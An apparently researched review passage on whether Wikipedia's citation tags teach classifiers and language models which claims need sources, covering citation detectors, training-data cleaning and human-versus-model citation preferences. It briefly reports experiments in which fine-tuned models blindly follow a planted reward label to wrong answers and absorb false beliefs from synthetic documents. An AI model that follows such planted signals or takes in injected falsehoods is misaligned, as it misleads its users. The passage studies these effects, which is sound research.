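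The classifier was trained on featured articles and tested on sentences with citation needed tags. Over 15 runs, average F1 rose from 81.0 with ordinary training to 81.8 with the full method, and the share of tagged sentences it found rose from 83.7% to 85.6%. These gains are small compared with the variation between runs. However, the negative examples in the test were uncited sentences that nobody had tagged, so the method may have lost points for correctly spotting claims that editors had missed.

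Wright and Augenstein also asked two experts to relabel the 100 Wikipedia sentences that their models ranked highest. The experts' labels mostly matched the original ones, with an average F1 of 85.1. But the experts were judging whether each sentence made a checkable assertion about the world, a broader question than whether it needs a citation. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" is checkable, but Wikipedia's editors don't need to cite a source for it.

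The method assumes that every sentence with a footnote needs a source, which is not quite true, since editors may cite more than the policy requires. The more serious assumption is that the sentences with footnotes are a random sample of all those that need a source. Wright and Augenstein argue that each person marks only what seems clear-cut to them, and assume that the choices of many people add up to a random sample. That would work if editors' oversights were unrelated to the kind of claim, but the research on defensive and late citing suggests that they are related.

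In a hypothetical set of 100 statistics and 100 plainly worded accusations, every sentence needs a source. Editors have footnoted 90 of the statistics and 30 of the accusations, and the classifier has learned these rates exactly. Averaging its predictions over the 120 footnoted sentences gives a *c* of 0.75. The formula then gives each uncited accusation only a 14% chance of needing a source, although all of them do. For the uncited statistics it gives a value above 1, which in practice is treated as certainty. The method would therefore correct the ten missing labels for statistics but leave most of the 70 for accusations uncorrected.

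## What do classifiers trained on Wikipedia's labels learn?

Although these labels are uneven, classifiers can learn to predict them well. In English featured articles, the best classifiers are right about 90% of the time on sentences they weren't trained on. Testing them on other kinds of text gives the most useful evidence about what they have learned.

### Position and wording

Redi and colleagues used a recurrent neural network, an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Its input was the words of the sentence and the article section it came from. They sampled 10,000 sentences with footnotes and 10,000 without from 5,260 featured articles, then trained the network on half of the sentences and tested it on the rest, where its F1 was 0.904.

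Position could account for much of this score. Suppose a rule predicts a footnote for every sentence outside the article's opening section and none for those inside it. If openings contain a share *a* of the footnoted sentences and a share *b* of the sentences without footnotes, the rule is right in ½ + (*b* − *a*)/2 of cases. Redi and colleagues don't report this rule's accuracy, but their correlation of −0.62 between position and footnotes puts it between 78% and 81%. (It would be 78%, for example, if openings contained 56% of the sentences without footnotes and no footnoted sentences.) Guessing would score 50%, so position alone could account for about 30 points of the network's 40-point gain over guessing. By the same calculation, a rule based on the verb "say", which has a correlation of 0.107, would be right at most about 55% of the time.

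The network had also learned something besides position. Redi and colleagues tested it on sentences from random articles and on sentences that editors had tagged, where position is a poor guide. It did about as well there as networks trained on those sentences, although all the scores were lower than for featured articles. Footnoted and tagged sentences must therefore share some wording or subject matter that the network could pick up. This fits both readings. Editors who apply one norm in both places would produce such similarities, and a classifier could learn them as a list of typical words.

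A harder test used sentences from televised political debates in the UK and the US, which other researchers had labelled by whether they contained facts that needed checking. The network tended to label all of them as needing no citation. Redi and colleagues attribute this to genre, since people in debates don't talk the way Wikipedia is written. The version of the network they name for this test took only words as input, so missing section titles probably don't explain the failure.

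Fact-checkers and Wikipedia editors both want a source when a politician gives an unemployment figure, though their standards differ enough that some disagreement on other claims would be reasonable. Someone who understood why statistics need sources would recognise that need in speech as well as in an encyclopedia. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that this network had not learned the reasons for the norm.

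### Why a high weight on "claimed" explains little

Redi and colleagues also examined the network's attention weights to explain its decisions. For each word, the network computes an attention weight and a list of numbers that represents the word in its context. It multiplies each list by its weight, adds up the results, and bases its decision on the total and the section. The weights sum to 1, but they don't necessarily measure how much each word contributed to the decision.

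In *Can machine learning uncover Wikipedia's missing "citation needed" tags?*, an article for Wikipedia's editors, Redi, Morgan and colleagues (2019) highlighted words with large weights as a way to interpret the network's results. In a sentence that needed a source because it reported an opinion, "claimed" had the largest weight. In a scientific sentence, technical words such as "quantum" had large weights.

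The numbers for "claimed" also include information about the words on either side, because the network processes the sentence in both directions. A large weight on "claimed" could mean that the verb mattered, or that something else in the sentence did.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested how well attention weights match other measures of a word's importance, including how much deleting the word changes the output and how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent the word. They used recurrent networks much like the one for citations, on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. On a scale where 0 means no agreement in ranking and 1 means perfect agreement, attention and sensitivity mostly scored between 0.35 and 0.47 on classification tasks, and only about 0.1 on one of them. In simpler networks that do not mix information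 between words, the agreement was 0.65 to 0.81.

Jain and Wallace also changed the weights to see whether the output changed. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", which looks like a sensible explanation. They found another set of weights that highlighted "was" instead and gave practically the same output. Even shuffling the weights at random barely affected the output.

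*Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) challenged the assumptions behind this experiment. It found that the artificial weights did not perform as reliably as the ones a network learns, according to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022). If so, the existence of alternative weights doesn't prove that the learned ones are meaningless. The learned weights may still suggest what to investigate, but those suggestions need to be checked. Redi and colleagues don't report a check, such as replacing "claimed" with a neutral verb to see whether the prediction changes.

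Even if the check showed that "claimed" caused the decision, the result would fit both readings, because the norm requires sources for people's opinions and "claimed" often introduces one. To separate the two readings, a researcher would also need sentences that use "claimed" without an opinion that needs a source, and sentences that give such an opinion without using the verb. The published examples include only sentences that had a citation.

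### What neighbouring sentences add

The Wikimedia tool that Baigutanova and colleagues describe is a small multilingual version of BERT. Its input is the sentence, the neighbouring sentences, the language and the section title. The researchers trained it on 100,000 sentences, divided equally between English, French, German, Spanish and Russian, and tested it on 30,000 sentences from other articles in those languages and five more.

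The main metric reported is AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen footnoted sentence higher than a randomly chosen sentence without a footnote. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model's AUC was 0.765, and its accuracy was 69%. Context affected the AUC far more than model size did. With only the sentence itself as input, the AUC fell by 0.111, to about 0.65, while the best of the larger models raised it only to 0.777.

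Context matters under the norm too, mostly because a nearby footnote may already cover the sentence. But the model can't have learned to check for a footnote, because the researchers removed the references from the text. It could have used the neighbouring sentences to work out what the passage was about, which would also help a person applying the norm. Or it could have used them only to spot the ends of paragraphs. The researchers do not report how much of the gain came from each.

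The same study also tested the 2019 network on sentences from English featured articles, the kind of text on which it had earlier scored 0.904. Its AUC was 0.650, and it found only 39.5% of the sentences with footnotes. Its F1 was 0.491, below the 0.667 that a program would get by marking every sentence as needing a source.

Part of the explanation is that the two studies treat uncited sentences differently when they share a paragraph with a footnote. The new test includes them, so the classifier has to guess which sentence in a paragraph has the footnote. But that should mostly cause false alarms and doesn't explain why the network missed so many footnoted sentences, which both studies define in much the same way. Differences in how the researchers extracted the text may also have contributed. Whatever the cause, the original score depended heavily on the details of one dataset.

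Among languages that were not in its citation training data, the newer model did about as well in Portuguese, Persian and Italian as in the languages it was trained on, and somewhat worse in Chinese and Japanese. Its earlier training included text in many languages, so a pattern learned in one could carry over to another. That pattern could be a rule about which claims need a source or a tendency to cite certain subjects.

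### How far topic can carry a classifier

Quaremba and colleagues left out articles' opening sections to remove the most obvious cue. They took three 8-billion-parameter language models (Llama 3, Qwen3 and Aya) and replaced the part that generates text with a classifier. For each of 18 languages, they used 5,000 training claims and 500 test claims from different articles, half of them labelled as needing a source. The models also received the sentences next to each claim. In English, all three classified about 89% of the claims correctly.

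This rules out the article's opening as the source of the high score. However, the much smaller and older multilingual BERT scored 88.7%, so the extra knowledge in the larger models made almost no difference. Either errors in the labels kept all the models from scoring higher, or the task was easy enough to solve without much knowledge of the world.

The task may have been easy. All the examples of claims that need no source came from paragraphs without footnotes, which are rare in English featured articles outside their openings. Both English examples that Quaremba and colleagues print describe the plots of films, *Avatar* and *Aliens*. They don't report how many of the other examples came from plot summaries, but if many did, a model could do well by recognising the present tense, characters' names and a shortage of dates. Its predictions would match a real exemption in Wikipedia's rules,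 but it might not have learned anything about the claims that do need sources.

An older experiment shows how misleading such a difference can be. Ferschke, Gurevych and Rittberger (2013), in *The Impact of Topic Bias on Quality Flaw Prediction in Wikipedia*, trained classifiers to predict 12 warnings that editors put on whole articles. One is for articles that read like advertisements, and another, "in-universe", is for articles that describe a fictional world as if it were real. When the negative examples were random articles with no warning, the average F1 was 0.83, and the score for "in-universe" was 0.96.

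But editors only put the "in-universe" warning on articles about fiction, so the classifier could do well by recognising fiction. To prevent this, the researchers found articles that had once had the warning and used the versions saved when editors removed it as negative examples. The positive and negative examples now covered nearly the same topics. The average F1 fell to 0.70 and the score for "in-universe" to 0.69. Most of the words and phrases that helped the classifier most were now specific to the flaw, whereas many had indicated only the topic when the negatives were random.

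The 0.13 fall may exaggerate the effect of topic, because the matched task is harder for other reasons too. Editors sometimes remove a warning without fixing the problem, and a corrected article may still resemble the old version in most respects. Ferschke and colleagues also excluded tags attached to individual statements, including "citation needed", so a citation detector's score might not fall by the same amount. But sentences with and without footnotes also tend to come from different kinds of text, and most tests of citation detectors don't control for that.

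The results on hand-corrected claims from ordinary articles are more encouraging for the English model. If every correction changed a claim from "not needed" to "needed", the accuracy and F1 that Quaremba and colleagues report imply that the model flagged 30 of the 36 relabeled claims and only 2 of the 14 that stayed "not needed".

In articles where many claims lacked a needed footnote, the model's predictions matched the researchers' judgement more closely than they matched the footnotes. This is consistent with the model having learned the norm, but a model that flagged everything except plot summaries might get a similar result, depending on what the 14 claims were. The sample is also small, and the study doesn't report whether the people who corrected the labels had seen the model's predictions. The Italian model did worse, finding about 60 of the 89 claims that needed a source.

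### Translated claims and native ones

Quaremba and colleagues also trained models only on English claims and tested them in ten other languages, including Ukrainian, Indonesian and Albanian. When the test claims were machine-translated from English, accuracy was as high as 87%, only a few points below the score in English. When the claims came from each language's own Wikipedia, accuracy fell by 15 to 20 points.

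The result for translated claims is good evidence that the models did not depend on English word forms. A model that had memorised the string "claimed" could not have used it in Ukrainian. But translation preserves many other cues the models could have used, including numerals, names, dates and the subject of the article. A multilingual model also represents "claimed" and its Ukrainian equivalent in similar ways, so it could still have relied on the presence of such a word.

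The fall on native claims looks like evidence of the opposite. The models may have learned which subjects English editors footnote, or how English articles phrase things, which would be less useful in other languages. Or they may have learned something closer to the norm, and their correct judgements counted as errors because editors in other languages place footnotes differently.

Llama 3 did only slightly better when trained on each language's own claims instead of English ones, which suggests that English habits were not the main problem. Averaged over the ten languages, the model trained on English was right about 65% of the time on native claims, compared with about 67% for models trained on 5,000 claims in the language itself. In Bulgarian and Uzbek, the model trained on English did better.

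The English-trained models did well on translated claims in the same languages, so poor knowledge of the languages can't be the main reason. The native labels seem hard to predict from the text, whichever language the training data comes from. Further training the English-trained Llama model on 500 native examples added only 2 or 3 points on average, which also suggests that it wasn't just missing a simple local habit.

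This makes the fall much weaker evidence of shortcut learning, but it doesn't show that the models had learned the norm, because two models can have similar accuracy while getting different claims right.

### Do numerals explain the differences between languages?

If detectors relied heavily on numerals, they should do best in languages where numerals most clearly separate claims labelled as needing a source from other claims. English and German fit this pattern. In English, 39.3% of the claims labelled as needing a source contain a numeral, compared with 16.8% of the others. In German, the figures are 35.2% and 32.6%, and accuracy is 24 points lower than in English.

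This comparison, which Quaremba and colleagues don't make themselves, combines their description of the data with their results for Llama 3. The table below covers seven of the 18 languages. Its fourth column gives the share of all collected claims that come from paragraphs without footnotes and therefore count as needing no source.

| Language | Numeral in claims labelled "needed" | Numeral in claims labelled "not needed" | Share labelled "not needed" | Accuracy |
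|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 16.8% | 1.8% | 89.7% |
| Vietnamese | 40.3% | 25.6% | 5.5% | 80.1% |
| Russian | 31.4% | 28.5% | 3.6% | 78.9% |
| Portuguese | 34.9% | 31.6% | 1.5% | 78.6% |
| Albanian | 46.0% | 24.8% | 27.2% | 69.8% |
| German | 35.2% | 32.6% | 30.7% | 66.0% |
| Dutch | 26.0% | 21.7% | 38.2% | 61.2% |

Portuguese and Russian are exceptions, since the models were right nearly 79% of the time even though numerals are almost as common in one group of claims as in the other. Albanian is an exception in the other direction, with a gap nearly as wide as in English but an accuracy of only 70%. The correlation between the gap and accuracy is about 0.52 across all 18 languages, but it falls to 0.32 without English. With only 17 languages, a correlation that weak is little evidence of a relationship.

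The models must have used a good deal of information besides numerals to get their high scores. In a test with equal numbers of both kinds of claim, a rule that marked a claim as needing a source whenever it contained a numeral would be right about 61% of the time in English and 51% in German.

The share of claims labelled "not needed" predicts accuracy much better, with a correlation of about −0.76 across the 18 languages and −0.74 without English. The models do well in languages where editors rarely leave a paragraph without footnotes, including Portuguese and Russian. They do badly where paragraphs without footnotes are common, even in German and Dutch, which have plenty of training text.

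A likely explanation is that paragraphs lack footnotes for different reasons in different language editions. Where only one claim in fifty comes from such a paragraph, editors have probably left the footnotes out for a reason, as they do with plot summaries. Where a third of claims do, many will be ordinary facts whose source is at the end of the article, or which nobody has cited yet. No classifier could reliably tell those facts from the ones that have footnotes, however well it had learned the norm. The languages differ in other ways too, so the correlation doesn't prove this explanation, but it suggests that a classifier's accuracy depends at least as much on how consistently editors cite as on what the classifier has learned.

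### The same task in scientific papers

Wright and Augenstein (2021) ran a similar experiment on scientific papers instead of Wikipedia. In *CiteWorth*, they collected about 1.2 million sentences from papers in ten fields, from biology to economics, and trained models to predict which sentences had contained a citation. About 32% of the sentences had contained one.

Removing the citations without leaving traces was difficult. If a program deletes the names and year from "This was shown by the work of Smith (2010)", the remaining fragment shows that there was a citation, so a model could label such sentences correctly just by spotting the damaged grammar. When Wright and Augenstein deleted only the citations that their source data had identified, about 7% of the sentences in a sample still contained a trace of one. They reduced this to about 2%, partly by discarding every paragraph in which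 a citation came anywhere but at the end of a sentence.

On the cleaned data, a classifier based on word counts had an F1 of 54.3 out of 100, while marking every sentence as citing something would give 48. SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific text, scored 62.1. The best model was given the whole paragraph and scored 67.5, about 5 points more than the same model given single sentences. As on Wikipedia, context helped more than knowledge of the subject, at least the kind SciBERT gets from its training.

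They also tried positive-unlabelled learning, which treats sentences without a citation as undecided. SciBERT then found 82% of the citing sentences instead of 68%, but its precision (the share of flagged sentences that had a citation) fell from 57% to 49%. Some of the extra false alarms may have been sentences that should have had a citation, but we can't tell how many from the labels, which record only whether a sentence had one.

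Models also differed widely in how well they carried over to papers from other fields. Wright and Augenstein had expected this, because fields use citations differently. A model that had learned only the vocabulary of cited sentences in biology would do badly in economics, which uses different words. A model that had perfectly learned biologists' norm for citing might also do badly, if economists cite for other reasons. To interpret such a failure, researchers would first have to find out whether people in the two fields agree about which claims need a source.

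## What signs of sourcing do language models see in training?

A general language model gets only text, whereas a citation classifier learns from sentences that researchers have already sorted into two groups. What the language model can learn about sourcing depends on which footnotes and tags remain after engineers prepare its training text, and many preparation methods remove them.

### From wiki code to plain text

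Editors write articles in wikitext, Wikipedia's markup language. In an article's source code, an invented sentence with a footnote in the middle and a tag at the end might look like this:

`The bridge closed in March after inspectors found cracks,<ref>{{cite news |title=Bridge shut}}</ref> and nearby shops lost 30% of their trade.{{citation needed|date=June 2024}}`

Readers of the article see a small raised number after "cracks" and the words "citation needed" at the end. A typical cleaning program turns the code into "The bridge closed in March after inspectors found cracks, and nearby shops lost 30% of their trade." This removes both markers but keeps the numeral in "30%", which is a surface cue.

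*WPTokens* (2026), a dataset for studying how Wikipedia regulates itself, gives an example in which its parser separates one footnoted French sentence into a line of prose and eight other items: four links, the footnote, and three templates, one of them inside the footnote. The prose keeps no text from the templates. One of them displayed the name of a century, so the cleaned sentence has a gap after "à la fin du" ("at the end of the"). A "citation needed" tag is also a template, but it usually comes after the full stop, so removing it leaves the sentence complete. A model therefore can't tell from broken grammar that a tag is missing, whereas it could for some of the citations that Wright and Augenstein removed from scientific papers.

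*Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (2026), which covers South Slavic languages, describes a program that deletes every template except those on a list, along with the comments that editors hide in the code. Standard tools seem to remove footnotes too, because Baigutanova and colleagues had to modify the function that converts wikitext to plain text so that it would record where the footnotes had been.

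### What current datasets keep

Most people who build training datasets convert Wikipedia to plain text and lose the references, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face*. The dataset it describes, last updated in May 2026, keeps the references in separate fields. It also includes a machine-generated score for how much each article needs references, so a model trained on the full records would learn partly from another model's predictions.

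Three other open datasets differ in what they keep. The code of Oumi, a toolkit for training models, describes wikimedia/wikipedia as articles without markup or reference sections. Penedo's *FineWiki* (2025) covers 325 languages and is built from finished web pages rather than wikitext. It leaves out reference sections and message boxes, which would include the banners that ask for more sources. "Citation needed" tags are ordinary text within the paragraphs of a finished page, and the documentation doesn't mention whether the dataset keeps them. Of the three, only *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) includes talk pages, where editors discuss articles and rules.

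| Dataset | Footnote numbers and tags | Policy pages | Talk pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| wikimedia/wikipedia | Markup removed | No | No |
| *FineWiki* | Not documented for the main text; original wikitext in a separate field | No | No |
| *The Common Pile v0.1* | Text converted from wikitext; marks not documented | Probably | Yes |
| Wikimedia Enterprise | References in separate fields; tags not documented | No | No |

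*The Common Pile v0.1* probably includes Wikipedia's policy pages, because its description covers all pages of the English-language wikis, though it doesn't mention policy pages specifically. It uses only the latest version of each page. Wikipedia publishes its edit histories, as *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?* (2026) notes, but a model trained only on the latest versions never sees one editor tag a claim and another find a source for it.

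Wikipedia text can also reach a model through a web crawl, a mass download of pages that may include Wikipedia itself and sites that copy it. Engineers then run an extractor to separate the main text from menus and advertisements. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) compares three common extractors. One of them, jusText, scores whole paragraphs partly by how many very common words they contain, so a tag in the middle of a normal paragraph should survive. *AICC* (2025) uses a small language model to pick out the main content, with particular emphasis on preserving formulas, code and tables. There seems to be no published count of how many footnote numbers and tags any of these extractors keep.

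A large training set may therefore contain the bridge sentence twice, once from a cleaned dump with no markers and once from a mirror with both markers. Policy pages, essays and talk pages are also ordinary web pages, so a crawl can include the rule and the arguments about it even if the Wikipedia dataset leaves them out.

### What predicting a tag rewards

During training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. At the end of a sentence, a tag either follows or doesn't. If editors have tagged a share *q* of sentences like this one, and the model gives a tag the probability *p*, its average loss in bits is

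−*q* log₂ *p* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Training therefore rewards a good estimate of how often editors tag such sentences.

If editors have tagged 2% of the sentences in a set of articles, a model that predicts a 2% chance of a tag for every sentence has an average loss of 0.141 bits. If a tenth of the sentences contain the word "claimed", and editors have tagged 11% of those and 1% of the rest, a model that uses the word to predict tags has a loss of 0.123 bits. A model that instead picks out the tenth of the sentences that well-informed readers would doubt has the same loss if the tagging rates are the same, so training rewards the two models equally. A model could also reach this loss by using a topic that covers a tenth of the sentences and has the same tagging rates.

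A model would usually predict tags better by using both the verb and the doubt about the claim than by using either alone, so training does reward learning which claims people doubt, but only slightly. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025), an ordinary model with 1.6 billion parameters had a loss of about 3.7 bits per token. A 25-token sentence would therefore have a total loss of about 93 bits, and predicting tags better reduces that by roughly one part in 5,000. Models trained on billions of sentences do learn rare patterns, but a verb is easier to detect than a doubtful claim, so they probably learn the verb first.

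Even perfect predictions of tags would only reflect what editors do. Editors delete some kinds of accusations instead of tagging them, so the predicted probability of a tag after such an accusation would be low.

A cleaned Wikipedia dump has no citation tags for a model to predict. The text still contains numerals, reporting verbs and differences between article openings and later sections, but nothing in it connects these cues with sourcing. A model would have to learn that connection from other text, such as crawled copies of Wikipedia that keep the citation marks, scientific papers, or pages where people argue about evidence.

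### Source names that need not mean anything

Several experiments have tested what models learn from other signs of a document's origin or quality. Gao and colleagues put the address of the source website, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 on ten standard tests, against 55.7 for a model trained on the same amount of text without addresses. The model without addresses needed 50% more text to reach 56.7.

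Replacing each address with a random string gave the same average, 56.7. The strings meant nothing, so the benefit must have come from learning which documents belonged together.

Web addresses did affect how well the finished model answered questions. It scored 60.9% on a test of common sense when each question followed the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com. It scored 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The model may have learned which sites are reliable, or only that a trivia site's name tends to come before correct answers to quiz questions. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also helped, so some of the effect probably came from the words in the name.

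The training also differed from training on crawled Wikipedia pages, where a model has to predict each tag. The loss excluded the addresses, so the model could use them but never had to predict them.

Labels that rate quality directly seem to help less than web addresses. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), models trained with full web addresses did as well after 60 billion tokens as ordinarily trained models did after 100 billion, but adding scores for educational quality made no noticeable difference. Perhaps the models could already judge quality from the text. Topic labels made no difference either, although Gao and colleagues had found them about as useful as addresses.

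Labels can also hurt performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages whose hidden structure the researchers controlled. Given short prompts, models trained with labels were worse at inferring that structure than models trained without them, but they caught up when the prompts were longer. A model that always saw tags in training might similarly learn less about which untagged sentences need a source, though artificial languages are very different from Wikipedia text.

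### Following a label to the wrong answer

In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) tested what happens when a sign is always right during training. They fine-tuned (trained further) three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The note "(Reward: 5)" always appeared beside the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" beside the others, so a model could choose correctly by working out the answer or by finding the 5.

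When the researchers moved the 5 to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. Models trained without the notes chose it only 12% to 16% of the time. The models trained with notes still got 72% to 78% right on average when the test had no notes, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. They had learned to answer the questions, but followed the note when there was one. Telling two of these models to ignore the note made almost no difference.

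The nonsense word "Florp" worked as well as "Reward" in training, so the models didn't need to understand the sign. Its reliability mattered far more than its wording. In a test on science questions, a model followed a misplaced note 94.6% of the time if the notes had always been right in training, but only 5.3% of the time if they had been right half the time.

The models still responded to the ordinary meanings of words, however. One trained with "Reward" was most likely to follow words with a similar meaning and least likely to follow "Cost". Two of the models usually chose an option explicitly labeled "(Correct answer)" over one with a reward note. The models seem to have learned a habit of following labels, with some influence from the labels' meaning, but the experiment can't completely separate the two.

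### Warnings inside training documents

A "citation needed" tag resembles a warning more than a reward. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on insecure code labelled with warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The model then wrote insecure code in 76.7% of its answers, compared with 83.3% when the training code had no warnings and 16.7% before fine-tuning.

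Every answer from the model trained with warnings also reproduced the warning. The model had learned that the warning and the bad code go together, so it wrote both. A model that treated Wikipedia's tags this way would make doubtful claims and put "citation needed" after them. It might appear to know that such claims need sources, but it would neither look for a source nor leave the claim out.

The experiment is weaker evidence than its headline result suggests. All the rates for insecure code are multiples of one thirtieth, so each probably comes from about 30 answers. With samples that small, the study could not reliably detect even a 27-percentage-point drop in insecure code from the warning. A larger model might also behave differently.

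In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found something similar with a 70-billion-parameter model. To teach it each false claim, they fine-tuned it on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. In some versions, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic text meant to make language models believe something false. A longer notice also identified the false parts.

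The notices weakened the model's belief in blatantly false claims, such as a wrong law of gravity, but had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible ones. Yet when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the model easily recognised that they were false, so it could understand the notices without their affecting what it learned. Adding or removing the names of real, credible institutions did not change its belief either.

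One instruction did work when the researchers trained the model on conversations. They told it to pretend that the false claims were true, and it stopped treating them as true once the instruction was removed. The researchers suggest that the model learned the claims as part of a role. Wikipedia's tags aren't instructions to play a role, so this result probably doesn't apply to them.

### Learning which tag to trust

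Models can learn to use a sign of reliability if the rest of their training makes it useful. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions about famous people, replacing each name with a meaningless alias. Separate training examples, called definitions, linked an alias to a name, as in "xyz Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two random strings.

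Definitions that began with the first string always agreed with the answers to the training questions, while those that began with the second never did. For example, if "xyz" was defined as Cleopatra after the first string, the answer to a question about xyz's occupation was "queen". In a second round, the model saw definitions of new aliases but no questions about them, so the string was its only clue to which definitions to trust. When later tested on these aliases, the model did better on those whose definitions began with the reliable string. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs.

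The model had learned what each string implied about the text after it. The presence of a string can't explain the difference, because both strings were random and every one of these definitions had one. The difference disappeared when, in the first round, each string correctly indicated whether a definition agreed with the answers only 50% of the time. When this figure was 95%, the string affected what the model learned from a definition more than the definition's agreement with the answers did.

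Krasheninnikov and colleagues find it helpful to think of the strings as having come to mean something like "this is true" and "this is false", but point out that this interpretation would not have let them predict the result. On direct questions about whom an alias stood for, definitions with a completely new string did better than those with the reliable one. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable string more than to rely on the reliable one, though the reliable string did better than the new one when the researchers combined the two rounds of training. A simple classifier couldn't identify which string had introduced an alias from the model's internal activity as it answered, so the model probably wasn't recalling that a claim came from a bad source. The string seems to have affected how much the model learned from the definition during training.

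This doesn't really conflict with what Slocum and colleagues found. In the first round of the Pythia experiment, a model that used the strings could predict more of the training answers, but a model trained on the invented documents gained nothing from using the notices.

The difference between the strings also depended on their position. It appeared when the string came before the alias and the name. When the string came last, the difference disappeared on direct questions and was smaller on indirect ones. Wikipedia's "citation needed" tag also comes after the claim it marks. A model that processes text from left to right has already predicted the claim when it reaches the tag, so the tag may do little to change how much the model learns from that claim. The tag could still affect what the model learns from later sentences in the same article.

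### Wikipedia's own tags

None of these experiments used Wikipedia's tags, and no published study appears to have trained otherwise identical language models on Wikipedia text with and without them. Judging by the Pythia experiment, a model could learn to discount tagged claims if other documents contradicted them more often than untagged ones. But some editors tag statements they don't doubt, and most tagged claims may well be true. If tags are only weakly related to whether claims are true, training gives a model little basis for discounting tagged claims, even if it predicts the tags very well.

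If tags are left in the training text, next-word prediction trains a model to learn where they go. Ando and Harada attribute the models' preference for tagged sentences to the models' training data, which is plausible if that data included crawled pages with the tags still in place. A model trained only on cleaned text could show the same preference if it had learned in some other way that people ask for evidence for certain kinds of claim. When developers don't publish a model's training data, outsiders can't check which of these happened.

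## Do language models want sources where people do?

Ando and Harada ran the closest published test of this question, in which people and models chose which of two Wikipedia sentences should get a citation. They used 6,000 sentences that editors had tagged with complaints, mostly about something other than sourcing. Editors use "who?" and "when?" to request missing details, for instance, and "jargon" to request plainer wording. Ando and Harada sorted the tags into eight groups, took 750 sentences from each, and made 3,000 pairs, each with sentences from two different groups.

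One of 402 paid annotators judged each pair. The researchers repeated two pairs in each batch and rejected batches where the repeated pairs got different answers. They also removed 404 pairs that contained something other than a sentence, which left 2,596. Eleven models then judged the same pairs without web search or other tools.

This design measures which of two sentences needs a source more. Annotators couldn't answer that both needed one or that neither did, whereas an editor applying Wikipedia's rule has to decide about each sentence separately. The test also included only sentences that editors had complained about.

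### What people and models chose

The table shows how often each model made the same choice as the annotator, and how often people and models chose each of three kinds of sentence.

| | Agreement with people | Chose "citation needed" sentence | Chose sentence with a number | Chose sentence with a person's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 58.7% | 61.9% | 51.7% |
| DeepSeek | 62.7% | 73.5% | 57.3% | 42.9% |
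| Qwen Max | 62.4% | 68.6% | 59.6% | 47.4% |
| Llama 70B | 61.6% | 74.8% | 57.7% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.5% | 70.1% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5 | 61.2% | 68.6% | 61.6% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.6% | 70.0% | 55.8% | 42.5% |
| Mistral Large | 59.6% | 61.2% | 56.7% | 45.4% |
| Mistral Small | 57.3% | 64.5% | 48.0% | 43.9% |
| Command R+ | 56.5% | 60.4% | 57.6% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3B | 56.3% | 66.1% | 55.3% | 45.2% |
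| Llama 1B | 50.0% | 52.9% | 49.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50% agreement, so Llama 1B had learned nothing useful for this task and the best models had learned something. People's clearest preference was for citations on medical sentences, which they chose 75.9% of the time over vague ones and 66.3% of the time over unclear ones. Ando and Harada also interpret some smaller differences, suggesting for instance that readers want a citation to help them with text that is hard to understand. But each pair of groups had only about 93 judgements, so a split narrower than roughly 60 to 40 could easily be chance. Only four of the 28 pairs had a wider split, and in all four people preferred the medical sentence.

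Calculating from the published preferences, a rule that used only the group each sentence came from, and always picked the group people preferred in that combination, would agree with people about 57% of the time. This figure overstates the rule's accuracy because the same judgements are used to make the rule and to test it. The best models did several percentage points better, so they must have been responding to something in the individual sentences.

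### The 27% figure

The 27% in the abstract comes from Llama 70B, which chose "citation needed" sentences 74.8% of the time, compared with 58.7% for people. That is 16 percentage points higher, or 27% in relative terms. The introduction swaps the largest excesses for open and closed models, giving 19.5% for open models, which anyone can download, and 27.4% for closed ones. In the results table, Llama 70B, an open model, has the 27.4% excess, and Claude Sonnet 4, a closed one, has the 19.5%.

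Every model except Mistral Small and Llama 1B chose the sentence with a number more than half the time. Most had the same preference as people, but a weaker one, and the gaps for GPT-5 (0.3 points) and Claude (0.9 points) are too small to mean much. People chose sentences with names only 51.7% of the time, so they were close to indifferent, although the paper describes names as something for which people typically demand citations.

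Wikipedia's rule singles out contentious claims about living people, not names in general. A model that often doesn't flag sentences with names may therefore be correctly ignoring a surface cue, or it may be missing claims that could harm someone. Ando and Harada don't separate harmless mentions from accusations, so their result is consistent with either explanation.

Each choice also selects exactly one sentence, so a model that chooses one kind more often than people do must choose another kind less often. If sentences tagged "citation needed" contain fewer names than the rest, a strong preference for tagged sentences would by itself make a model choose sentences with names less often. Llama 70B and DeepSeek, which chose tagged sentences most often, are among the three models that chose sentences with names least often. Claude doesn't fit this pattern, since it chose tagged sentences far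 more often than people did but sentences with names about as often as they did.

### Does the excess make models agree less with people?

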